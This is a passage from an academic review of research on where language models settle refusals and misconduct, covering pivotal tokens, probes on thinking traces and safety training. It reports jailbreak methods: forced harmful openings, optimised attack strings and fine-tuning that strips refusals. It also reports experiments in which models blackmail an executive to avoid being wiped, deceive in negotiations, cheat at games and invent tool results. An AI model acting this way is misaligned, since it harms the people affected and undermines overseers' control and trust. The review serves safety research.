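The same bound applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, because its gradient is a weighted difference between the same kind of terms for the two responses. The theorem limits how much the late positions change but doesn't prove that the early ones change enough to produce a refusal, which Lyu and colleagues assume.

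To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with an existing refusal and an existing harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in those responses. For both kinds of response, the average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that the same thing can be said in many ways in natural language, and present the result as support for a softer version of their assumption.

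The derivation needs token probabilities much higher than 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the bound in step 3 is about 0.14C. With ε = 0.5, it is 2C, which is weaker than the limit of about 1.4C that holds for any token, however unlikely. The average could include many near-certain tokens, but the uncertain ones would still produce sizeable updates.

There are also many more late tokens than early ones. Suppose the first five tokens of a 300-token refusal each have a probability of 0.1 and the other 295 each have a probability of 0.5. The derivative of each token's log probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, so the derivatives add up to 4.5 for the opening and 147.5 for the rest. Their contributions may partly cancel out in the shared parameters' gradient, but we can't conclude from autoregressive consistency of this strength that the opening dominates training.

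A more plausible explanation combines this account with Young's. The model may learn a lot from later tokens in a refusal, but mostly about how to phrase the refusal. If every likely next word continues the refusal, learning to prefer one of them doesn't affect safety.

Qi and colleagues measured the loss and gradient at each token position while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, which removed refusals. Both were much larger for the first few tokens. After six updates, the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. This fits the idea that the model could already continue a harmful answer and mainly had to learn to start one. The gradients might be spread differently when a base model first learns to refuse.

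### Position or decision?

These explanations don't all predict the same thing when the decision comes later in the response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* argues that position itself matters, because later tokens depend on longer contexts and so receive a weaker training signal. Its main evidence is that KL divergence falls from about 1.8 to about 0.5 over the response. But every explanation discussed here predicts such a fall when the response opens with its decision.

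The late divergence peak in *ShallowDefend*, near the token that states the decision, distinguishes the two explanations. Overwriting that decision also made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. These results favour Young's account, in which training acts where the outcome is decided. In ordinary refusals, the outcome is probably decided near the start, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

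The training data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that, in pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the signal that distinguishes the two is often concentrated in the early tokens. A method that learns from these pairs would then learn most from their openings.

But preference pairs also contain complete harmful answers, so training can act on the middle of a harmful response even if the model would never write one itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary direct preference optimisation with a staged version. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better. These results count against Young's broader claim that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment,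 because staged training suppressed later unsafe tokens more strongly without a separate reward for recovering from a harmful start.

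## Whether the decision is made before any word is written

Forcing a model to begin with "Sure" can overturn a refusal, but it doesn't show what determines the outcome when nobody interferes. The model's processing of the request may already have made one outcome nearly certain before it writes its first word. Reasoning models are a good test of this because they write a thinking trace before they answer, which many developers hope they will use to work out whether a request is acceptable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) argues that current models rarely use it that way.

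The researchers gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful requests, mostly worded to get around safety training, and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. They chose difficult harmful requests because the safer models refuse nearly everything in some standard tests. Four classifiers judged the final responses, and a response counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

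### A probe on the first thinking token

The researchers had each model answer every prompt once and recorded the final-layer activation at the first token of the thinking trace. They then trained a linear probe to predict from this activation whether the final response would be a refusal. For this test, they increased the number of harmless prompts to 6,750. They report the probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing scores 0.5. As a control, they trained a second probe whose only input was which token the model had written.

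| Model | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate | AUROC from activation | AUROC from token identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.971 | 0.499 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.939 | 0.601 |

These AUROCs cover all the prompts together. The activation probe also had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 on the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts on their own, so it does more than distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

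The identity of the first token predicts almost nothing, probably because it hardly varies. The control would score exactly 0.500, as it does for Olmo, if every trace began with the same token. So in these models, the first thinking token is not pivotal in the average sense.

Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points in the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because the activation at each point depends only on the text so far, and half a request may not show what the user wants.

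They measured the distance between the average activations of refusals and compliant responses across the thinking trace, relative to the spread within each group. The two groups were well separated at the start, much closer together through the middle, and well separated again at the end. Five more models, including the larger Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

### Differences between prompts

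The activation at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt. If a model answers the same request 100 times and refuses 60 times, that activation is the same every time, apart from rounding errors, so no probe could use it to tell which 60 responses will be refusals. The same is true of the activation at the first thinking token when that token is identical across responses. At most, a probe could use these activations to estimate how likely the model is to refuse.

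A high AUROC is compatible with a lot of remaining uncertainty, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A probe that detects only which half a prompt belongs to has an AUROC of

0.95² + ½ × (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.95

The first term is the chance that the refusal comes from the often-refused half and the compliant response from the other half. The second term counts ties, where both come from the same half, at half weight.

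If the refusal rates were 85% and 15% instead, the AUROC would be 0.85. The outcome would have 1 bit of entropy before the prompt is known and 0.61 bits after, so the sampled tokens would determine more of the outcome than the prompt does. But a probe could also score 0.85 by imperfectly predicting an outcome that the prompt fully determines, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this problem in research on mathematical reasoning. Applied to refusals, it is

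AUROC = λ × AUROC within prompts + (1 − λ) × AUROC between prompts

where λ is the share of refusal-compliance pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt. Ri and colleagues used one response per prompt, so λ is zero. Their result comes entirely from comparing different prompts.

Bulut showed how much this can matter by reconstructing a published experiment in which a probe predicted from the first four tokens whether a maths solution would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. On the 22 problems whose outcomes varied enough, with 256 solutions each, it scored 0.496 within problems, no better than guessing. A probe trained on differences within problems reached only 0.556 at token 32.

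Collecting several responses per prompt doesn't fix the problem unless researchers also analyse each prompt separately. In the data for *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the pairs of correct and incorrect answers were answers to different questions. A measure of the model's confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 within questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, where a predictor given only each task's difficulty scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

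Ri and colleagues' prompts also differ in ways that a probe could easily detect. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench but only 3% of those from another collection, CoCoNot. A probe that detected the style of each collection would predict many refusals correctly without detecting anything like a decision. The early signal may still be genuine, because the prompt may make one outcome almost certain for most requests. Researchers need to sample several responses to each prompt to find out how many requests could still get either outcome.

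### What later thinking changes

Ri and colleagues did sample repeatedly in their next experiment. For each prompt, they generated eight thinking traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each shortened trace they sampled eight final responses. If q is the share of refusals among those eight, then

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 scales the variance so that an even split gives the maximum value of 1. If 5% of responses go against the majority, the variance is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. In all four models, continuation variance was below 0.2 once the trace had reached 20% of its length, and it fell further after that. Ri and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly continues in a direction set early on.

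Some cases could still be undecided when the average is below 0.2. With only eight samples, a fair coin gives 0.875 on average, so a value of 0.2 could mean that 23% of the shortened traces were coin flips and the rest were completely settled. The result also doesn't show that the first fifth of the trace settled the outcome. To show that, the paper would need to find much higher variance when the model starts from the prompt alone, but it compares the variance only with a coin flip. The first fifth of a 1,000-token trace is also 200 tokens, which is far more than a few, and any of them might matter.

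The description of the method suggests that the model had to answer as soon as the trace was cut, as it did in a related test that varied the amount of thinking. If so, low variance means that the immediate answers agree with one another, but they could still differ from the answer the model would have given after it finished thinking. In the related test, three of the models tended to comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests as the trace got longer, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

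Another experiment compared answers with and without thinking, using 32 responses per prompt in each condition. Depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority label. At the low end, thinking changed the majority label for 30% of prompts, which is a lot if the decision had already been made. But thinking didn't improve both error rates for any model. It either reduced harmful responses and increased over-refusals, or did the reverse. The safety defences that Ri and colleagues tested mostly made the same trade-off.

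### Changes of mind in the text

Thinking traces sometimes appear to shift between refusal and compliance, with a sentence about the dangers of a request followed by one about how to answer it. To see whether these shifts affect the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts. Three large models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, shifted between refusal and compliance at least once.

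For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 final responses from each point. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of responses already had the same outcome. The significant effects were nearly always in the direction the text suggested.

This is direct evidence that much of the apparent deliberation makes little difference. It is less conclusive about switches that occur while the outcome is still open. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, then with 100 responses on each side the refusal rate has to change by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and smaller effects would be counted as no effect.

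The test also can't detect an influential sentence that doesn't argue for or against answering. For example, in the distilled model whose first sentence largely determined whether it complied, "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" led to compliance, while "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to refusal.

### Many responses to one prompt

The more prompts are borderline, the more often the choice of tokens can affect whether a response is safe. *The Instability of Safety* gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary harmful requests are borderline. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of them did not get the same label in all 20 samples, but only 7% to 12% had fewer than 16 of the 20 samples agree. Some kinds of request were borderline much more often than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of requests involving copyrighted material had this low level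 of agreement, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether the thinking trace decides the outcome for a given prompt. The researchers generated five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five responses from each trace. A judge scored each response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table compares the standard deviation of scores across all responses to a prompt with the standard deviation across responses from the same trace, both averaged over prompts.

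| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The researchers take the drop as evidence that the trace influences refusal, but part of it is an artefact of sample size. Suppose one of a prompt's 25 responses complies by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Calculated separately for each trace, it is 0.4 for one trace and zero for the other four, which averages 0.08. That is a 59% drop even though the trace had no influence. The drops for the first three models, which are between 38% and 49%, are therefore hard to interpret. The 93% drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

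Individual prompts provide clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, two of the distilled Llama model's traces led to full compliance in all ten new responses, and the other three led to refusal in all ten. This would be almost impossible if the trace made no difference. The outcome was fixed during the trace, after the model had finished reading the prompt.

To see where the outcome became fixed, the researchers took 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest of its thinking and the answer. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome usually became predictable after the first few sentences. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became predictable gradually over the whole trace. The models differ in both size and training, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

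Ri and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B and found little variation after the first fifth of the trace, but they averaged over all their prompts, whereas the 32 prompts were selected because different traces led to different outcomes. The best reading of the two studies together seems to be that GPT-OSS-20B's answer to most requests is settled early in the trace, while its answer to a few stays open for much longer.

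*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 responses to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models that don't write a thinking trace. Probes on the activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens predicted refusal well for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B but much less well for Mistral-7B, where either refusals or non-refusals were rare.

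With the prompt fixed, these activations can differ only because the model has written different tokens. If the probes also succeed on new samples, the first few tokens must already have shifted the odds of refusal, as the idea of early pivotal tokens predicts. But the experiment covers only one prompt, and with 100 responses and many layers to choose from, some probes could score well by chance.

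### Refusal signals that fade late

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a decision to refuse that disappears just before some reasoning models answer. They trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary responses and applied it throughout the models' thinking traces. In poorly aligned models, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the refusal score rose and stayed high for most of the trace, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In Phi and Qwen3 models, the score dropped little or not at all.

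Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse but that something suppresses this intention. The probe could have learned to recognise harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusals came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of ordinary responses came from everyday conversations. In that case, a model could recognise a request as harmful throughout its thinking without ever being likely to refuse it. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness appearing at the end of the user's instruction and refusal only after it.

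The score falls at the fixed markers that end the thinking trace. These markers are much the same in every response, so the choice of token can't be what changes the outcome. More likely, the network combines information from the preceding text at this point. Yin and colleagues found that switching off a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, brought harmful responses below 10%. This is causal evidence that processing at the end of the trace can still affect whether the model refuses.

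They also found that cutting the thinking short made refusals more common. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that three of their four models comply more often after longer thinking. In those models, thinking does affect the decision, often for the worse.

A strong signal late in the trace could also mean that the probe detects what the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A probe trained to find the final answer at the same positions succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

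The effect isn't universal. In a different test, on exam questions with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. But the effect could explain why, in Ri and colleagues' data, refusals and compliant responses separate again at the end of the trace, where the model is about to write either an apology or an answer.

### Changing the activations

If an early activation contains a decision, changing the activation should change what the model does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model's choice of whether to call an external tool. Probes could predict the choice before the thinking began, in some cases with high confidence. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task, and the thinking trace often contained a justification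 for the new choice. An early activation can therefore steer the reasoning that follows it, though for some models and tasks the intervention seldom changed the choice.

Other attempts have been less successful. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a reasoning model's final answer in advance with some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

The written trace seems to partly determine whether a model refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that steering a distilled model's activations reversed its refusals less often when they kept the original trace than when they removed it. When the model wrote a new trace under steering, that text kept some of its effect on the answer after the steering stopped. The text of the trace would have mattered less if the activations at the end of the prompt had already settled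 whether the model would refuse.

### Larger models and harder questions

The safety experiments mostly used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on exam questions. When a question mainly required recalling a fact, probes could identify the final answer long before the reasoning text revealed it. On difficult, multi-step science questions, the models appeared to work the answer out as they went. Backtracking and similar moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, which suggests that some changes of mind in the text are real.

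Refusals may follow the same pattern, with blatant requests settled by the prompt and ambiguous ones settled during the thinking. Ri and colleagues' check on Qwen3-32B can't show whether this holds in larger models, because it also compares refused prompts with answered ones. A better test would sample many traces for each ambiguous request and let the model finish its thinking from each point where a trace is cut.

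## Harmful decisions in long chains of thought

Whether to refuse a request is a single decision, but some harmful actions take several steps. To blackmail someone, a model has to identify a secret, recognize that it could be used as a threat, and write the threat. Its thinking trace may run to dozens of sentences before it acts, and the outcome could become fixed at almost any of them. Researchers usually study such traces one sentence at a time because this takes far less computation than resampling at every token.

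### A blackmail scenario

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the role of Alex, a fictional AI assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. At 4:53 pm, Alex learns from the inbox that the firm's new technology chief will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that nobody else can stop this, and that the chief is having an affair. The researchers adapted the scenario from work by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic.

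They tested four models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the much larger Qwen3-235B, a Llama-based model called Nemotron Ultra, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. A judge model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

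Their basic measure is counterfactual importance. For a sentence S, they take the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place, and compare the outcomes:

importance(S) = KL(outcomes after a different sentence ‖ outcomes after S)

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence once can be misleading, because the model may write the same idea a little later. Suppose a model blackmails 80% of the time if its trace mentions the affair as leverage, and 20% of the time if it never does. If the model brings the affair up again in 90% of continuations, deleting one mention lowers the blackmail rate only to

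0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

The deletion seems to have a six-point effect, although the idea is worth 60 points.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure how hard an idea is to remove. They resample from the sentence and look for its closest match anywhere in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample from there and repeat. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. Their stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations from which the content is gone for good:

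importance++(S) = KL(outcomes when nothing like S appears again ‖ outcomes after S)

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient category in all four models and vanished after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and equally likely, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points, which is smaller than the typical difference between two batches of 100 continuations from the same distribution. Sentences that made plans, such as one proposing to email the executive about his affair, mattered more.

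Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes. They counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation, which makes this conclusion more convincing. But they don't claim that the models lack a self-preservation motive. Every continuation still follows a prompt that announces the wipe, and a model could react to that without writing about it.

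The result for plans is less reliable, because the stricter measure selects continuations by what the model writes later. Suppose a planning sentence has no effect, and half of all continuations end in blackmail with or without it. Nearly all the continuations that end in blackmail will restate the plan, so the measure excludes them. Most of the remaining continuations end without blackmail, which makes the sentence wrongly appear to have a large effect. The same bias would exaggerate the importance of self-preservation statements if they tended to accompany blackmail, so the near-zero result for them is more trustworthy.

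The stricter measure also doesn't match the definition of a pivotal token, which allows the model to write anything after the replacement. Basic importance is closer to that definition, and it was fairly uniform across the categories. The blackmail experiment is therefore better evidence about which ideas matter than about where in a trace the outcome changes.

### Influence that builds up gradually

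In another experiment, Macar and colleagues found that influence was spread over the whole trace. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice exam questions, with or without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The hinted answer was always wrong. They kept 40 problems where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each problem, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

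They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first sentence of the trace, and sampled 100 completions. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the trace they inserted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though the prompt no longer contained the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase.

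The ten traces that the paper plots individually mostly rise gradually, as does the average over 40 problems. The average alone couldn't establish this, because it could look gradual even if every trace had one sharp jump, as long as the jumps came at different places. The hint seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

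The choice of traces may partly explain this. If a model decided at a single point to defer to the professor, it would probably write that down, and the researchers would have excluded the trace. Influence may be more concentrated when the model openly discusses the hint.

In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The researchers grouped similar sentences from thousands of traces and measured how much each group changed the chance of a yes. Among the groups with the largest effects, reminders that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised that chance by up to 7.5 percentage points, and remarks that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

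### Inserted sentences

To test whether a model's reasoning affects its behaviour, researchers often insert their own sentence into the reasoning and see what changes. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence at that point. For an on-policy edit, they sample many candidates for the next sentence from the model and choose one with the meaning they want, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

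They tried both kinds in the blackmail scenario and in a scenario they call whistleblowing, where the model might expose the executive's private conduct. Off-policy sentences mostly barely changed the rate of misconduct. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the misconduct. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after an insertion, with results for maths problems for comparison. It leaves out cases where the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

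| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
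| Same model, same point (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than the others, so their larger effect on the final outcome must come largely from how the plan changed or what the model wrote later. In maths, the handwritten sentences changed the plan most often.

On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, whereas the model's own "However, that's speculative" rejects the idea it has just written. A handwritten sentence that addressed the same idea might work just as well. Off-policy text can also have a strong effect, as when supplying the words "I apologize" made a base model refuse most harmful requests. A handwritten doubt that fails to change a model's behaviour is poor evidence that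 the reasoning has no influence there.

### Sudden turns towards deception

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured how often a single sentence makes deception much more likely. They built five settings in which deception is advantageous but the prompt never asks for it: a card game, directions through a maze, investment advice, a used-car sale and a job negotiation. For each starting situation, they kept one deceptive and one honest trace, and sampled 50 continuations at selected sentence boundaries. They counted a "commitment juncture" wherever one sentence changed the probability of deception by more than 30 percentage points.

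| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump towards deception | Honest traces with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

The jumps towards deception came late, on average 57% to 67% of the way through the trace, whereas a refusal is usually clear from its opening words.

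A low figure in the table may mean that the model was already likely to deceive, rather than that it drifts into deception gradually. Along a deceptive trace, the probability of deception goes from its starting value p₀ to nearly 1, so the changes add up to about 1 − p₀. If a model deceives 90% of the time in some situation, the probability rises by only about 10 points along a deceptive trace but falls by about 90 along an honest one. This probably explains why the second column tends to rise as the first falls. In the job negotiation, the Llama model had a jump in 4% of deceptive traces and 71% of honest ones. In the maze, the smaller Qwen model had a jump in 82% of deceptive traces and 2% of honest ones.

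The maze results also depend on a broad definition of deception. Any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map.

Merrill and Srivastava then checked whether the wording of a trace could predict these jumps. They trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used only words had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54, which is close to guessing. Those that used the model's final-layer activations scored between 0.65 and 0.71. A list of words that signal deception in one setting is therefore unlikely to work in another.

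### Early causes and late signs

A model may first mention cheating long after its chance of cheating has changed. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2 Thinking guess a secret number using a program that answered "higher" or "lower" and was wrong 30% of the time. The program's source code showed which file contained the number. When the model discussed cheating in its first thinking trace, it typically did so 88% of the way through, so the decision looks late.

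But the traces had begun to differ much earlier. After each paragraph, the researchers measured the probability that the model would continue with "But maybe we can cheat". The traces were often more than 300 paragraphs long, but they split into two groups within the first ten. About 80% of runs in the group where this probability was relatively high ended in cheating, compared with few in the group where it was low.

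Resampling showed that the early text was partly responsible for the cheating. The model cheated in 96 of 147 runs with one set of first paragraphs and in 63 of 167 with another. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, cheated in 6 of 99 ordinary runs. When the researchers restarted it from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. That paragraph restates the task and its restrictions and doesn't mention cheating.

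This is some of the best evidence that a short, innocuous passage can strongly affect whether a model misbehaves. But the K2.5 result comes from one paragraph of a run already known to have ended in cheating, so a typical opening could have a much smaller effect.

Companies such as OpenAI don't let outsiders resample their models from the middle of a thinking trace. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* (Gerson and Aditya) therefore resampled whole actions, each consisting of hidden reasoning, a tool call and its result. OpenAI's o3 played a version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent and could either spend points on a hint or cheat. In the resampled runs, cheating became more likely after o3 tried to read the opponent's source code, even though the failed attempt gave it no useful information. Going straight to a practice game made o3 more likely to choose the hint.

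The analysis covered only four o3 runs, with 20 continuations at each point. GPT-5 showed no consistent pattern, with gradual changes in one run and abrupt ones in others. The method also can't separate the effect of trying to read the code from the effect of the reasoning just before it.

### Signals in an agent's activations

Several studies from 2026 look for the start of misconduct in a model's internal activations. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks with broken tools or missing files, and the model sometimes invented results instead of reporting the problem. A detector predicted deception with an AUROC of 0.90 even when it was not given the last seven steps before the deception became visible in the agent's behaviour. When they applied their detectors from the start of each run, the average AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after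 ten.

The paper describes deception as a process that develops during the task. But it used greedy decoding, so no random choice could change the outcome. The rising AUROC shows when the detectors could predict the outcome, which may be well after it was determined. Pushing the activations towards honesty made 121 of 216 deceptive runs honest, but also made 13 of 48 honest runs deceptive.

Other signals may reflect the circumstances that lead to cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal of a task going badly. It rose over the turns before a model cheated on difficult coding tasks, and subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in a Qwen model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so a high value there doesn't show that the model has decided to cheat.

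The timing of these signals also differs between models. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of cheating rose late in a Qwen model's reasoning. In a Falcon model, they rose late when the training data contained few examples of cheating and were spread more evenly when it contained many. In an example from *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a detector's score stayed low for most of the reasoning and rose when the model decided to return an object that would pass any equality test. A late rise could still have an early cause, as it did in the Kimi runs.

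### From a decisive sentence to a decisive token

A sentence can be decisive even if no single token in it is. The change in the probability of deception over a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens, so a 30-point rise over 15 tokens could come entirely from one token or from a two-point rise at each.

The averaging argument that ruled out some of the cliff tokens in maths can narrow the search here too. If the probability of deception is b before a token and a after it, then

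P(token) ≤ b / a

If one token raised the probability of deception from 30% to 70%, the model can't have given that token a probability above about 43%. A single token can therefore change the probability of deception sharply only when the model is uncertain about that token, and it usually isn't at the start of a firm refusal.

To find out how the effect is distributed across the tokens of a decisive sentence, researchers would have to resample at every token. For a 15-token sentence, 50 continuations of about 400 tokens at each position would total 300,000 tokens, which is feasible for a few hundred examples. None of these studies did this, so their evidence for sudden turns applies only to sentences, paragraphs and actions.

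## Training aimed at the tokens that matter

A developer can use the idea of pivotal tokens without finding every one. If refusals usually depend on the first few words, a developer can protect those words from later training, or make safety depend less on them so that a response with a harmful opening still ends in a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried both in their 2024 paper.

### Teaching a model to recover

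Ordinary training data contains almost no refusals that follow a harmful start, so Qi and colleagues made 256 such examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each combines a harmful request, a harmful answer from a version of the model that no longer refused, and a refusal from the original model. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens and appended the refusal. In one example, the response begins with the first step of building a bomb, stops mid-sentence, and continues with "I cannot fulfill your request".

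Training then minimises

0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y | z)]

Here E is an average over training examples, z is an ordinary instruction and y is the original model's response to it. The second term discourages changes to normal behaviour. Half the time k is 0, which gives a standard refusal example, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model learns to refuse after them without being trained to write them.

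| Attack | Harmful responses, original model | Harmful responses after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many samples at different settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After recovery training, the first five tokens were much less pivotal in the counterfactual sense. Forcing a harmful opening raised the harmful-response rate from near zero to 42% before the training, but only to about 3% afterwards. The test openings came from a different model than the training openings, so memorisation can't explain this. But the longest test opening was 40 tokens, well within the range used in training, and an attacker who controls the start of the response could supply several hundred.

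Recovery training helped less against the optimised string. Attackers choose such strings to make the model begin by agreeing, but the string stays in the prompt throughout the response, so it may keep influencing the model after the opening.

The training made the model slightly less useful on ordinary tasks. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its responses with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure whether the model more often refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

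### Holding the opening in place

Recovery training gives limited protection against fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers, the recovery-trained model still answered 55.2% of harmful requests harmfully, compared with 88.9% for the original. Many companies let customers fine-tune their models, so Qi and colleagues also designed a loss that limits how far fine-tuning can move the opening tokens:

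L = −Σ (2/β) log σ(β log r), summing over the tokens of the example response

Here r is the token's probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the aligned model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β can differ between positions, and a larger β means a tighter constraint. The loss follows from a standard argument in reinforcement learning:

1. Suppose training maximises the value V of each token, minus β times the KL divergence from the aligned model. The best next-token distribution is P*(w) = P_aligned(w) × exp(V(w)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
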